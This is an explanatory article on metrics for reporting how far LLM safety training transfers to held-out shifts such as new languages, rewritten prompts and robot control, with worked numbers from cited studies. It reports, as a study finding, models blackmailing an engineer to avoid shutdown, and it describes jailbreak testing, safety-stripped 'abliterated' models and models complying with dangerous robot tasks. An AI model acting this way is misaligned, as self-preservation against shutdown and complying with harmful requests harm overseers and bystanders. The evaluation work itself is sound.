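# Metrics for reporting how far safety training generalizes to held-out shifts

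## What must be measured before transfer can be scored?

Safety training is meant to make an AI model behave safely, for example by refusing harmful requests or not deceiving its users. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots and AI agents, are first pretrained to predict the text in an enormous collection of documents. Developers then tune the model on sample conversations so that it follows instructions, and they add safety training during or after that stage. They may give the model good responses to imitate. They may also train it on pairs of responses to the same prompt, one safe and one unsafe, so that it favors the safe one. Direct preference optimization (DPO) is a widely used method for training on such pairs.

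No training set contains everything that users will ask, so researchers usually test a safety-trained model twice. The in-distribution (ID) test uses unseen prompts from the same source as the training prompts. The other test uses a held-out shift, which is a set of prompts that the developers kept out of training and that differ from the training prompts in a chosen way, such as language, attack style or task. Researchers also call these prompts out-of-distribution (OOD). The basic measurement on both tests is the failure rate, the share of prompts on which the model behaves unsafely. Researchers call it attack success rate, harmful response rate or false acceptance rate, depending on the test. Transfer is the extent to which an improvement on the ID test also appears under the shift.

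### Why the ID result is not enough

The difference between the two tests mattered for Anthropic's Claude 4 models. Most of their safety training was ordinary chat without tool use. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Teaching Claude Why* that this had been enough for models used mostly for chat, but not for models that act through tools. In fictional workplace dilemmas, the models sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. An ID test made of chat prompts could have missed this behavior.

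Adding the troublesome prompts to the training set does not solve the problem. Kutasov and colleagues trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 transcripts in which an assistant declines a temptation much like those in the test. The rate of misaligned behavior fell only from 22% to 15%. Training on responses that also reasoned about the ethics lowered it to about 3%, and a larger set of these responses lowered it to about 1%. Yet training on test-like scenarios did not reduce misalignment on broader automated audits. Training on a far smaller data set, in which a user faces the dilemma and the assistant only gives advice, worked as well on the original scenarios and better on an audit. The score on the original scenarios therefore could not distinguish two models that behaved differently on the audit.

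### The four cells

The test under the shift must also be run, with the same prompts, on the untrained baseline, which is the same model before the safety training under study. A held-out failure rate of 20% after training is a large improvement if the model failed on 90% of those prompts before training, but it means the model got worse if it previously failed on 15%.

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, from March 2026, shows how a baseline can change the interpretation of results. The researchers took a model about the size of o4-mini, an earlier OpenAI reasoning model, and trained one copy on 230,000 documents about AIs that behave well. They trained a second copy on as many documents about AIs that behave badly, and a third through the same pipeline without either set. On multiple-choice questions close to the documents, the copies scored in the expected order.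 On chat tests, both document-trained copies scored at least as well as the third, and mostly about the same as each other. On tests where the model acts as an agent, the three copies' average scores did not differ significantly. Scores on nearly all the chat tests also rose during later reinforcement learning that had no safety content, and without the third copy, an observer could easily have credited the documents with that rise.

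Testing the untrained baseline (b) and the trained model (t) on two sets of prompts gives four failure rates. Every transfer metric combines some or all of them.

| | ID prompts | Held-out prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained baseline | b_ID | b_OOD |
| Trained model | t_ID | t_OOD |

The raw generalization gap, for instance, uses only the bottom row, while headroom closed works down a single column.

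Suppose a developer trains a model to refuse harmful requests and tests it on ID prompts and two held-out sets, one harder than the ID prompts and one easier. The numbers in this example are invented.

| | ID | Harder held-out set | Easier held-out set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained baseline | 20% | 60% | 5% |
| Trained model | 2% | 20% | 1% |

Either set could be said to show better transfer, depending on whether we compare the failure rate after training or the reduction from training. On the harder set, the trained model still fails on 20% of prompts, ten times its ID rate, but training cut the failure rate by 40 percentage points, compared with 18 on the ID prompts. On the easier set, the trained model fails on only 1% of prompts, but training cut the failure rate by just 4 points.

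Baselines do differ this much between test sets in practice. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Alignment Methods* (Janiak, Moska and colleagues, 2025) reports all four cells for several training methods, starting from a small LLaMA model tuned on instructions without safety data. Before safety training, the model gave unsafe answers to 19.5% of ID prompts, 58.1% of prompts in one held-out set and 91.3% in another. After DPO, the rates were 1.5%, 11.0% and 2.4%, so the model was almost as safe on the set where it had done worst as on the ID set. The ID baseline may be low partly because of how the researchers selected prompts. For training, they chose prompts with one safe and one unsafe recorded response, but for the ID test they chose prompts for which both recorded responses were safe. If those test prompts are milder, even the ID set is not quite a sample of what the model trained on.

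### What counts as untrained

An "untrained" baseline is a model that has not had the safety training under study, though it has almost always had other training. Several models can serve as this baseline.

The purest baseline is the pretrained model, but it is awkward to test because it continues text and does not reliably answer requests. It may fail to help with a crime only because it fails at requests in general. In some experiments, Kutasov and colleagues addressed this by first tuning the pretrained model on a small set of generic chats to get it used to the format. Janiak and colleagues instead chose an instruction-tuned model without safety data, which is easier to interpret because it can answer requests but has not yet been trained when to refuse. OpenAI's third copy is similar. It comes from the same pipeline with one step left out, which is the cleanest way to isolate that step's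 effect. A company may instead compare with its previous release, as Kutasov and colleagues do with Claude Sonnet 4 when they report the fall from 22%. But a previous release has had its own safety training, so this comparison measures what the new training adds to the old.

The choice of starting model can determine how much improvement a study reports. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (Kumar, Smith and Yadav, 2026) mostly used "abliterated" models, whose built-in safety behavior had been removed. The abliterated LLaMA-3-8B gave harmful responses to 93.8% of the prompts in AdvBench, a standard collection of harmful requests, and DPO reduced this to 15.6%. When DPO was instead applied to Meta's original release, which already refused almost everything, the rate afterwards was 0.0%. The second run produced the safer model, but it can show almost no gain, compared with 78 points for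 the first. An abliterated model is also an imperfect substitute for one that never had safety training, since traces of the old training may remain and make the behavior easier to restore.

### Same prompts, same judge

Within a column, the baseline and the trained model must be tested on the same prompts. Otherwise the difference between their scores mixes the effect of training with differences in prompt difficulty. This is harder to ensure when attacks are tailored to each model. Kumar and colleagues tested five jailbreaks, which are techniques for getting a model to drop its refusals. Two used attack text that was fixed in advance and identical for every model. The other three search for a new attack against each model, so the wording differs between models. A column for one of these attacks can still be fair if the list of harmful goals and the attacker's search budget are held constant,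 and a report should state both.

The prompts behind the two columns must actually differ. Kumar and colleagues checked this by using a simple classifier to distinguish their training prompts from the benchmark prompts. It scored between 0.964 and 0.998 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation, compared with 0.503 for two halves of the training data. This shows that the benchmark prompts differ from the safety data, but not that the model had never seen such prompts, because pretraining data is vast and, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes, usually opaque. *A Survey on Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2024) also points out that if test material already occurred in pretraining, a drop in performance reflects the distance from everything the model has learned from, not just from the latest training set. *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026)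 avoids this problem only in a toy setting, where a model trained from scratch on simple stories without typos is tested on text with typos. For ordinary language models, "in-distribution" has to mean "like the safety-training data". The baseline offers some protection because it shares the trained model's pretraining, so whatever that pretraining covered is present in both rows.

A judge, usually another language model, decides which responses count as failures. Every cell needs the same judge, because switching would change the definition of failure, but using one judge does not guarantee equal treatment. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared the verdicts of automated judges with human ratings of 6,642 responses. On responses to plain harmful requests, one judge was right 45% of the time for Llama-3.1-8B and 58% for a larger Gemma model. Both figures are lower than a normal test would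 give, because the sample contains only responses that another automated judge had already flagged as harmful, which leaves out most of the easy refusals. The difference between models is worrying here because the two rows of the table are two different models.

Safety training often changes how a model writes as well as what it agrees to do. In *Know Thy Judge*, Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025) found that a change of style alone could raise the share of harmful responses that a judge misses by up to 24 percentage points. If the judge in the running example caught every baseline failure but missed 24% of the trained model's failures, a true t_OOD of 20% would be measured as 15.2%, and the trained model would appear nearly five points safer because of its style. Kumar and colleagues compared their judge with human annotators on 200 responses and found 93% agreement. In 13 of the 14 disagreements,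 the judge had passed a response that the humans considered unsafe. The agreement figure pools untrained and trained models, so it doesn't show whether the judge misses unsafe responses at the same rate for both.

### Same unit

The study by Kumar and colleagues also has a problem that no choice of judge can fix: its headline ID result and its held-out results measure different things. The study proposes a curriculum for DPO that moves from easy preference pairs to hard ones, and compares it with ordinary DPO. The held-out results are rates of unsafe behavior: harmful response rates on three safety benchmarks and success rates for the five attacks. The headline ID result is reward accuracy, the share of test pairs in which the model assigns a higher probability to the safe response than to the unsafe one. In this test, the model only scores existing texts and does not write its own.

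The retained share is the safety gain on the held-out prompts divided by the safety gain on the ID prompts. It cannot be computed for LLaMA-3-8B with ordinary DPO on AdvBench, because the ID results do not include rates of harmful responses. On the held-out prompts, that rate falls from 93.8% (b_OOD) to 15.6% (t_OOD), a gain of 78.2 points. The only ID figure is the trained model's reward accuracy of 88.9%. The remaining 11.1% cannot be used as t_ID, because ranking two given texts wrongly is not the same as giving a user an unsafe answer. Even the ID gain in reward accuracy is unknown, since there is no figure for the untrained model.

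A model's accuracy on preference pairs can be a poor guide to how safely it responds. When Kumar and colleagues repeated their experiment on a larger and noisier data set, Qwen3-8B's reward accuracy was 61.0% with ordinary DPO and 62.1% with the curriculum, but the average harmful response rate on the held-out benchmarks dropped from 58.5% to 23.2%. *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2* (2026), by contrast, reports a DPO run in which a small Brazilian Portuguese model reached nearly perfect accuracy on the training pairs but then refused none of 16 held-out harmful requests. In *Unintentional Unalignment* (2024), DPO on pairs that often consisted of two refusals achieved its training objective, but Llama-3-8B-Instruct's refusal rate on the training prompts fell from 74.4% to 33.4%.

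DPO trains a model to make the preferred response more likely relative to the rejected one, which can happen even when both become less likely. The lost probability then shifts to other responses, which may well include a helpful answer to the harmful request.

This rules out a transfer score but doesn't undermine Kumar and colleagues' main result, which compares training methods on the same held-out prompts. The two missing cells could be filled without new data. If the untrained and trained models both answered the prompts from the 2,185 pairs in the ID test set, the existing judge could score the answers to get b_ID and t_ID.

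## What does the raw generalization gap show, and what does it hide?

The raw generalization gap is the trained model's failure rate on the held-out shift minus its ID failure rate:

raw gap = t_OOD − t_ID

In the running example, the gap is 20 − 2 = 18 percentage points on the harder held-out set and 1 − 2 = −1 point on the easier one. A positive gap means the model is less safe under the shift than on the ID test, and a negative gap means it is safer.

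The raw gap can be calculated without a baseline, which is useful for commercial models because outside researchers can rarely test the version that existed before safety training. *Refuses in Chat, Complies with Arms* (Sun, Leet and colleagues, 2026) tested seven recent models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on five dangerous tasks, such as putting a can of compressed air on a burner. The models refused 73% of requests for text instructions, but only 18% to 25% of the tasks in tests where they controlled a simulated robot. If every non-refusal counts as a failure, the failure rate rises from 27% to between 75% and 82%, a gap of 48 to 55 points. GPT-5.6 Sol had the largest possible gap, since it refused every text request but none of its trials on a physical robot.

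Without safety training, these models might have refused nothing in either setting. But someone deciding whether to let a chat model run a robot needs to know how the existing model behaves, and the gap shows how badly the chat result would mislead them.

The gap hides how much the training reduced failures. On the easier set in the running example, the untrained baseline has a gap of 5 − 20 = −15 points, compared with −1 for the trained model. Judged by the gap alone, the untrained model looks better, although it fails ten times as often on the ID prompts and five times as often on the held-out ones.

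### A model with little safety to lose

Li, Sovrano and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Alignment–Utility Asymmetry under Semantic-Preserving Transformations*, studied a shift that changes how a prompt looks but not what it means. They rewrote text in a reversible way and adapted several models to work with the rewritten text. They then measured failures on 100 harmful AdvBench prompts in both forms, counting a response as a failure only if two judge models both rated it sufficiently harmful. They also tested the models' general abilities, or "utility", with exam questions in both forms, including math problems from the GSM8K benchmark.

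| Model | Failures, original | Failures, rewritten | Raw gap (points) | Math score, original | Math score, rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B, adapted | 3.7% | 67.7% | 64.0 | 63.3% | 64.3% |
| Mistral-7B, adapted | 80.3% | 78.0% | −2.3 | 52.7% | 54.0% |
| GPT-4.1 mini, not adapted | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0 | 85.7% | 0.0% |
| GPT-4.1 mini, adapted | 13.3% | 74.3% | 61.0 | 83.0% | 88.0% |

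Mistral-7B fails on about four-fifths of the prompts in either form, so its gap of −2.3 points is not evidence of good transfer. Llama3-8B has a gap of 64 points, yet it fails less often than Mistral-7B on the rewritten prompts. A failure rate cannot exceed 100%, so the gap cannot exceed 100 − t_ID, which is 19.7 points for Mistral-7B. Li and colleagues therefore do not use Mistral-7B to judge the size of the effect.

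The same problem can distort a ranking. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) compared guardrails, which are separate models that screen prompts and block harmful ones. It ranked them by how much their accuracy dropped from 1,300 prompts in public collections to 145 new prompts. Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B ranked first with the smallest drop, 6.5 points, from 56.2% to 49.7%. Granite-Guardian-3.3-8B, a larger related model, dropped 37.9 points, from 84.8% to 46.9%.

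On the new prompts, those two models are 2.8 points apart, and the margin of error for that set is about 8 points. On the public prompts, the larger model is ahead by 28.6 points. Young recommends using generalization rather than overall accuracy as the primary metric for guardrails. A buyer who followed this advice and used the gap to measure generalization would choose the smaller model, which does much worse on familiar attacks and little or no better on new ones.

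Dividing by the amount of safety that the model had to lose is a partial remedy. *LSR* (2026), a safety benchmark for West African languages, takes the refusal rate in another language (R_L) and the refusal rate for matched prompts in English (R_EN), and calculates the share of English refusals that disappears:

share lost = 1 − R_L / R_EN

A value of 0.55 for Igala, a language spoken in Nigeria, means that 55% of the English refusals are lost. Suppose one model refuses 98% of harmful prompts in English and 80% in another language, while a second refuses 20% and 2%. Both have a raw gap of 18 points, but the first has lost 18% of its refusals and the second has lost 90%.

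This formula still has no baseline, so it counts every English refusal as safety that could be lost, including any that the model would have given before safety training. It is also unstable when the English refusal rate is close to zero, because one or two prompts can then change the result a lot.

### A model that cannot read the prompts

GPT-4.1 mini's gap was zero before adaptation for a different reason. The model could not work with the rewritten text, and its scores on all three exams fell to 0%, from between 79.3% and 90.7% on the original questions. A model that cannot understand a harmful request will not give a useful answer to it, so its failure rate is also zero.

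After Li and colleagues adapted the model, its failure rate was 13.3% on the original prompts and 74.3% on the rewritten ones. Rewriting lowered its score by 9.7 points on MMLU, a test of knowledge in many subjects, but raised its scores by 1.0 point on ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions, and by 5.0 points on the math problems. The earlier gap of zero was therefore not a sign of robust safety training.

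The adaptation itself could have damaged the model's safety, since a tenth of the training data was harmful requests with compliant answers. Li and colleagues checked this by adapting Llama3-8B on harmless examples only. The model then failed on 1.7% of the original prompts and 40.3% of the rewritten ones. That is a gap of 38.6 points, compared with 64.0 in the main experiment. The harmful examples seem to have widened the gap, but it was still large without them.

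Poor understanding can also make a gap look too large, depending on how failure is defined. Li and colleagues count only harmful answers as failures, so a confused model scores as safe. The robot experiment counts the absence of a refusal as a failure, so a model that overlooks a danger scores as unsafe. One task told the model to stab "the thing that's not the bread" when the other object was a baby doll. On the physical robot, GPT-6 Sol never recognized the doll, so it could not object to stabbing it. *LSR* raises a similar concern about languages that a model knows poorly, where it may refuse less often because its answers are less coherent.

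### Capability as a control

Researchers can check for this problem by measuring a capability gap, which is the change in the model's performance on harmless tasks with and without the same shift. If this performance holds steady while the safety failure rate rises, the shift has weakened the model's safety more than its general ability. If it collapses, the raw gap is hard to interpret because the model may not have understood the harmful prompts.

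Li and colleagues compare how much each measure changes, but they do not put utility and safety on one scale. Subtracting the adapted GPT-4.1 mini's 9.7-point loss on MMLU from its 61.0-point rise in failures would give a "net" gap of 51.3 points with no clear meaning, because a wrong exam answer and a harmful response are different events, and there is no basis for treating one point of the first as equal to one point of the second. A model can also get about a quarter of four-option exam questions right by guessing, and there is no matching floor for harmful responses.

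Exams are also a poor match for harmful requests, which usually ask for open-ended writing. For a closer match, Li and colleagues wrote a harmless counterpart to each of the 100 harmful prompts, with the same subject, structure and approximate length. For example, a request for an article on trafficking endangered species became a request for an article on protecting them. Across four adapted models, rewriting reduced success on the harmless prompts by only 0.7 to 4.4 points but raised failures on the harmful prompts by 51 to 64 points.

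Qwen2.5-7B's 63.3-point rise in failures is informative because the model could still follow ordinary requests when they were rewritten. Its success on the matched harmless prompts fell only from 85.3% to 83.7%. The math score alone would have suggested that the model could barely use the rewritten text, since it fell from 75.0% to 4.7%.

A model with a low exam score may still understand the gist of a text. Li and colleagues also tested Llama3-8B on rewritten text that they had damaged with random insertions. At one level of damage, its scores on all three exams fell to 1% or less, but it still failed on 45% of the harmful prompts. The researchers read its answers to the harmless counterparts and found that 28% followed the request coherently and another 12% were partly on topic. A model can comply with a request when it understands only the gist, but it usually needs the exact details to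 solve a math problem.

The size of the gap also depends heavily on which prompts the model restates in ordinary text before answering. In the main experiment, the models restated exam questions but not harmful requests. Li and colleagues also tried treating both kinds of prompt the same way, using Llama3-8B adapted on harmless examples only. When the model restated neither kind, its failure rate on rewritten prompts was 41.3%, close to the original 40.3%. When it restated both, the rate fell to 14.3%, apparently because putting the request in ordinary text restored the model's usual refusals. The gap did not disappear in either case.

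As a narrower control in the robot experiment, Sun and colleagues gave some of the robot-controlling models a list of the objects on the table, to check whether the models were complying only because they had not recognized the objects. The models refused 18% of tasks with the list and 19% without it. Models with the same list refused the burner task and two others in 172 of 210 samples when they only described their plans in text, but never refused those three tasks when they controlled the robot.

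So the models did not comply merely because they could not name the objects. The list cannot show whether they thought about the consequences. On the physical robot, models complied with the burner task in 174 runs and never mentioned pressure, explosion or flammability, though the same models cite these dangers in text. Sun and colleagues call this a failure of reasoning. It could equally count as a failure of safety training, if such training should make a model consider dangers it already knows about, and the raw gap is the same either way.

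### Lost transfer or a harder test

A third explanation for a large gap is that the held-out prompts are harder to handle safely, which a capability control cannot rule out. In the running example, the untrained baseline fails three times as often on the harder set as on the ID prompts, so the trained model's 18-point gap may partly reflect this difficulty. One way to adjust for this is to subtract the baseline's gap from the trained model's.

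This problem came up earlier in other areas of machine learning. *WILDS* (2020), a collection of data sets for studying shifts, includes a task in which a model trained on photographs from Europe finds heads of wheat in photographs from North America. If wheat grows more densely in the North American fields, the heads are harder to pick out, and even a model trained on those fields would do worse. Comparing the European-trained model's accuracy on the two continents would then exaggerate the effect of the shift.

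*WILDS* recommends keeping the test set fixed and changing the training data instead. On the same wheat photographs, a model trained partly on data from the test regions scored 63.3%, while one trained without such data scored 49.6%. The 13.7-point difference is a better estimate of how much the shift lowers performance, because both scores come from the same test set.

Sometimes this comparison shows that the shift did not cause the gap. *WILDS* also examined records of police stops in New York, where the task was to predict whether a pedestrian suspected of carrying a weapon had one. Accuracy differed greatly between racial groups and between locations. Training models on the groups or locations with the worst results did not reduce the differences, which suggests that the records for those groups and locations were noisier.

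Li and colleagues ran a similar check on safety training. They added examples of refusals to the adaptation data in the setup where Llama3-8B had failed on 40.3% of rewritten harmful prompts. The failure rate barely changed, to 38.3%, when the examples were in ordinary text, but fell to 8.3% when the same examples were in rewritten form. Since the model could refuse most of the rewritten prompts after training on similar ones, most of the original gap came from safety training not transferring to the rewritten form, rather than from the prompts being unusually difficult.

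Test sets can differ in difficulty even when researchers try to make them the same. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues built a new test set for ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs, by closely following the original procedure (*Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, 2019). Accuracy was 11 to 14 points lower than on the original test set. They concluded that the new images were slightly harder. When they used only the easiest of their candidate images, accuracy returned almost exactly to its original level. Small decisions about which examples to keep can therefore produce a gap of more than ten points without any deliberate shift.

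If a study reports accuracy, the gap also depends on the mix of harmful and harmless prompts in each set. By Young's totals, 500 of the 1,300 public prompts were harmless, but only 10 of the 145 new ones were. A guardrail that let everything through would be right on 38.5% of the public prompts and 6.9% of the new ones. Its accuracy would drop by 31.6 points even though it treated every prompt the same way.

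LlamaGuard-3-8B, one of the tested guardrails, comes close to this. It let through 97.3% of all harmless prompts and blocked 21.8% of all harmful ones. If those rates had been identical on both sets, its accuracy would still have dropped by about 24 points, close to the 26.2 that Young reports. For Qwen3Guard-8B, the same calculation accounts for only about 3 of the 57.2 points, so that model did get much worse on the new prompts. A failure rate computed only on harmful prompts avoids this problem.

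Differences in testing procedure can also create a gap. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, argue that attack success rates are comparable only if they estimate comparable quantities. Some studies give an attacker one attempt per prompt, while others allow many attempts and count the best result. Suppose each attempt has an independent 2% chance of success. The failure rate is then 2% with one attempt per prompt, but 1 − 0.98^10, or about 18%, with ten. Testing ID prompts once and held-out prompts ten times would therefore produce a gap of about 16 points from the number of attempts alone.

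### One name for different quantities

Researchers also use "generalization gap" for other calculations. *aiXamine* (Deniz, Boshmaf and colleagues, 2026) ran 46 tests on 121 language models and divided the tests into categories, such as topics or types of attack. Its "average generalization gap" is the difference between a model's best and worst category scores within a test, averaged over models. The gap was 47.0 points for resistance to jailbreaks, 16.8 for safety alignment and 13.6 for robustness to unusual writing styles and typos.

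This calculation does not separate prompts that resemble the training data from those that don't. A model's worst category could be one that its developers trained on heavily. If the three test sets in the running example were categories, the spread would be 20 − 1 = 19 points, while the raw gaps are 18 and −1. The spread can never be negative, and it tends to grow with the number of categories, because having more categories makes an unusually high or low score more likely. The 47.0 points for jailbreaks are therefore not comparable with the 61.0 points that Li and colleagues found for the adapted GPT-4.1 mini.

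Recht and colleagues use "generalization gap" more narrowly. They divide the drop in accuracy between an old and a new test set into three parts. One comes from tuning models to the old test set, and another, the "distribution gap", comes from differences between the sources of the two sets. The third, the generalization gap, is the random error from testing on a limited sample, which is about one point in either direction with 10,000 images. The quantity of interest in safety research is closer to their distribution gap.

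The sign of the gap also depends on whether a paper measures accuracy or failure rate. Young lists the change for Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B as −6.5 because accuracy fell, but the same result is a gap of +6.5 points in failure rate.

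## How much of the safety gain is retained under the shift?

The retained share, R, brings back the baseline, which the raw gap leaves out. It is the held-out safety gain divided by the ID safety gain:

R = (b_OOD − t_OOD) / (b_ID − t_ID)

If R is 100%, training lowered the failure rate by as many percentage points under the shift as it did on the ID prompts, while an R of 0% means training didn't change the failure rate under the shift.

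In the running example, the gains were 18 points on the ID prompts, 40 on the harder held-out set and 4 on the easier one. R is therefore 40/18 = 222% on the harder set and 4/18 = 22% on the easier one. Taken literally, these values mean that the model kept more than twice its safety gain on the harder set and lost almost four-fifths of it on the easier one.

Neither reading is right. Training had three times as many failures to remove on the harder set as on the ID prompts, and it left a third of them. On the easier set, it could remove at most 5 points, and it removed 4 of them. Even a model that never failed on the easier set would have an R of just 5/18, or 28%. In general:

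highest possible R = b_OOD / (b_ID − t_ID)

A held-out set with a low baseline therefore caps R at a low value, however well the training transfers. (Dividing R by this maximum gives the headroom closed on the held-out set.)

This happened to one of the models in *How I Aligned Your Model* (Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag, 2026). The researchers trained several models on refusals and harmless answers in 44 languages, then tested them on translated prompts from HarmBench, a public collection of harmful requests. Sixteen of the test languages were absent from the training data.

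| Model | Failures, trained languages | Failures, held-out languages | R | Highest possible R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 16.0% → 2.0% | 16.0% → 2.1% | 99% | 114% |
| Apertus-8B | 10.2% → 1.1% | 11.0% → 2.3% | 96% | 121% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 24.3% → 2.8% | 15.1% → 3.3% | 55% | 70% |

After training, Olmo fails only half a percentage point more often in the held-out languages than in the trained ones, a smaller difference than Apertus shows. Its R of 55% suggests that almost half of the improvement failed to transfer, but R is low mainly because Olmo already failed less often in the held-out languages before training. At that stage it failed on 4.1% of prompts in Welsh and 5.4% in Armenian, but 33.0% in Czech, possibly because it knew some of the held-out languages too poorly to write a harmful answer. The final failure rates give better support than R does to Neuwinger and colleagues'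 conclusion that the training teaches refusal behavior that transfers across languages.

### The same comparison in points

Subtracting the two gains avoids the division. The ID gain minus the held-out gain is:

(b_ID − t_ID) − (b_OOD − t_OOD)

The same four terms can be put in a different order:

(t_OOD − t_ID) − (b_OOD − b_ID)

The first bracket is now the trained model's raw gap, and the second is the baseline's. The shortfall in the safety gain therefore always equals the amount by which training widened the gap.

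| | ID gain − held-out gain | Trained gap − baseline gap | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harder held-out set | 18 − 40 | 18 − 40 | −22 points |
| Easier held-out set | 18 − 4 | −1 − (−15) | +14 points |

The first row has the same numbers twice only because b_ID and t_OOD both happen to be 20%. Training narrowed the gap on the harder set and widened it on the easier one.

Economists call this quantity a difference in differences. They might compare the change in employment in a state that raised its minimum wage with the change in a neighboring state that did not, and attribute the difference to the policy. The method relies on an assumption about what would otherwise have happened. For safety training, the assumption is that if the training transferred fully, it would remove the same number of points from both sets.

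That assumption fails when the baselines are far apart. On the easier set, even a perfectly safe model would score 18 − 5 = +13 points, almost as bad as the actual +14. The measure in points is easier to handle than R, but it depends just as much on the baseline's failure rate.

Yoon, Park and Ritter (2026), in *Who Pays More for Safety?*, also measure gains in percentage points. For each language, they subtract a safety-trained model's rate of unsafe responses from that of an abliterated version of the same model. They plot each language's gain against the gain in English, without dividing one by the other. The plot shows both gains, which R and the difference in differences do not.

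### When training makes the shifted case worse

R is negative if training lowers failures on the ID prompts but raises them under the shift. Qin, Wang and colleagues (2026) report an example in *Multilingual Safety Alignment via Self-Distillation*. As a comparison for their own method, they trained Qwen-3-8B, an open model from Alibaba, to imitate safe responses in English, Chinese, Arabic and Bengali. They tested it on MultiJail, a set of 315 harmful prompts translated into several languages.

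The average failure rate in the four trained languages fell from 13.7% to 4.9%, a gain of 8.8 points. Korean and Javanese were not in the training data. The failure rate in Korean fell from 13.3% to 5.7%, so R was 86%. In Javanese it rose from 19.7% to 35.9%, a gain of −16.2 points, so R was −184%.

An R of −184% means training added 1.84 points of failure in Javanese for every point it removed in the trained languages. The minus sign matters more than the size of the number, because the size also depends on the ID gain. If that gain had been twice as large, R would have been −92%, although Javanese speakers would have been no safer. The result also depends on the prompts. On PKU-SafeRLHF, a second set of harmful prompts, the same training slightly lowered the Javanese failure rate, from 18.0% to 16.6%.

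Transfer measures in other fields also use the sign this way. *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (2025) defines a Transferability Index for models that have improved at math. A positive value means the improvement carried over to another kind of task, and a negative value means the model got worse at it. Among more than 20 models, the gains carried over in some but not in others.

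R is also positive when training makes a model worse on both sets, because both gains are negative and the minus signs cancel. If failures rise by 5 points on the ID prompts and 10 points under the shift, R is 200%, the same as if they had fallen by those amounts. R only makes sense as a share when the ID gain is clearly positive.

### When the ID gain is small

R is unstable when its denominator is small, which can badly distort a comparison. For example, in the PKU-SafeRLHF results for the same Qwen-3-8B model, the average failure rate in the four trained languages fell by only 1.8 points, from 13.1% to 11.3%, and the failure rate rose in Chinese and Bengali.

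| Test set | Gain, trained languages | Gain, Korean | R for Korean | Difference in differences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiJail | 8.8 points | 7.6 points | 86% | +1.2 points |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 1.8 points | 8.2 points | 455% | −6.4 points |

The Korean gain is nearly the same on both test sets, but R is five times as high on the second, almost entirely because the gain in the trained languages is smaller there. If that gain had been 0.9 points instead of 1.8, R would have doubled to about 910%, while the difference in differences would have changed by only 0.9 points.

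The problem is likely whenever the baseline model is already fairly safe, as most released models are. A model that fails on 2% of ID prompts before training can gain at most 2 points, and with a few hundred test prompts, a handful of responses can change the measured gain from 2 points to 1.

The same difficulty arises in finance. *Spurious Predictability in Financial Machine Learning* (2026) compares how well a trading model seems to predict the data it was built on with how well it predicts later data. The ratio between the two becomes undefined as the evidence from later data approaches zero. The study therefore sets a minimum for the denominator, but uses this ratio only to rank models within the study. Its main measure is the difference between the two, which needs no minimum.

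Reporting the two gains separately avoids the problem. *When In-Distribution Gains Fail* (2026) does this for reward models, which score responses by how much people would prefer them. The study trains a strong model on the judgments of a weaker one, then reports its improvement over the weaker model separately for the original kind of data and for unseen kinds. A third score subtracts a penalty if the strong model falls below the weaker one on the original data, so that a method can't score well by sacrificing performance there. R lacks this safeguard, since a smaller ID gain raises it.

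### Testing a claim of language-agnostic safety

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *ACTR*, studied transfer between languages in reasoning models, which write out their reasoning before giving a final response. These models often reason in English even when the user writes in another language. Sometimes a model flags a request as dangerous in its reasoning but complies in its final response, which is in the user's language.

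When the researchers replaced Qwen3-8B's reasoning about prompts in six languages with its reasoning about the English versions, its average failure rate fell only from 16.09% to 16.03%, so worse reasoning does not seem to be the cause. They concluded that the model made too little use of its reasoning when it wrote the response.

The training method ACTR tries to strengthen the connection between a model's reasoning and its response. A judge model classifies each separately as safe, unsafe or invalid (unnatural or irrelevant). The model being trained receives a reward if both are safe or both are unsafe. Training changes only a small set of neurons that matter more when the reasoning is present than when it is absent. The training data consisted of 700 harmful queries in each of six languages: Chinese, Korean, Thai, Afrikaans, Nepali and Bengali.

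Zhang and colleagues then tested four languages they had not used in training: Swahili, Javanese, Bulgarian and Vietnamese. Qwen3-8B and Gemma4-12B-it, an open model from Google, both had fewer failures in all four. They read this as a sign that ACTR teaches "language-agnostic safety behavior" rather than refusal patterns tied to particular languages. This is plausible because responses in every language start from the English reasoning.

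Calculating R requires the average gain in the six trained languages. The published post-training averages also include English, which was not a trained language, so it must be excluded. For Qwen3-8B, the seven-language average on MultiJail is 1.63% and the English rate is 0.63%, which gives (7 × 1.63 − 0.63) / 6 = 1.80% for the trained languages. The average before training was 16.09%, so the ID gain is 14.3 points. For Gemma, the same calculation gives a fall from 8.41% to 1.80%, a gain of 6.6 points.

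These trained-language results are "ID" only with respect to language, because the training queries came from a different collection. That suits the question, since the test prompts for the six trained languages and the four held-out ones come from the same source. The results below also include English, a fifth language that ACTR did not train on. R is calculated from the unrounded rates.

| Model and language | Before | After | Gain (points) | R | Highest possible R |
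|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Qwen3-8B**, trained languages | 16.1% | 1.8% | 14.3 | | |
| Swahili | 62.9% | 1.3% | 61.6 | 431% | 440% |
| Javanese | 12.7% | 0.6% | 12.1 | 84% | 89% |
| Bulgarian | 11.8% | 1.0% | 10.8 | 76% | 82% |
| Vietnamese | 6.7% | 2.2% | 4.5 | 31% | 47% |
| English | 11.8% | 0.6% | 11.1 | 78% | 82% |
| **Gemma4-12B-it**, trained languages | 8.4% | 1.8% | 6.6 | | |
| Swahili | 8.3% | 3.5% | 4.8 | 72% | 125% |
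| Javanese | 10.8% | 8.6% | 2.2 | 34% | 163% |
| Bulgarian | 10.8% | 5.4% | 5.4 | 81% | 163% |
| Vietnamese | 7.6% | 5.1% | 2.5 | 38% | 115% |
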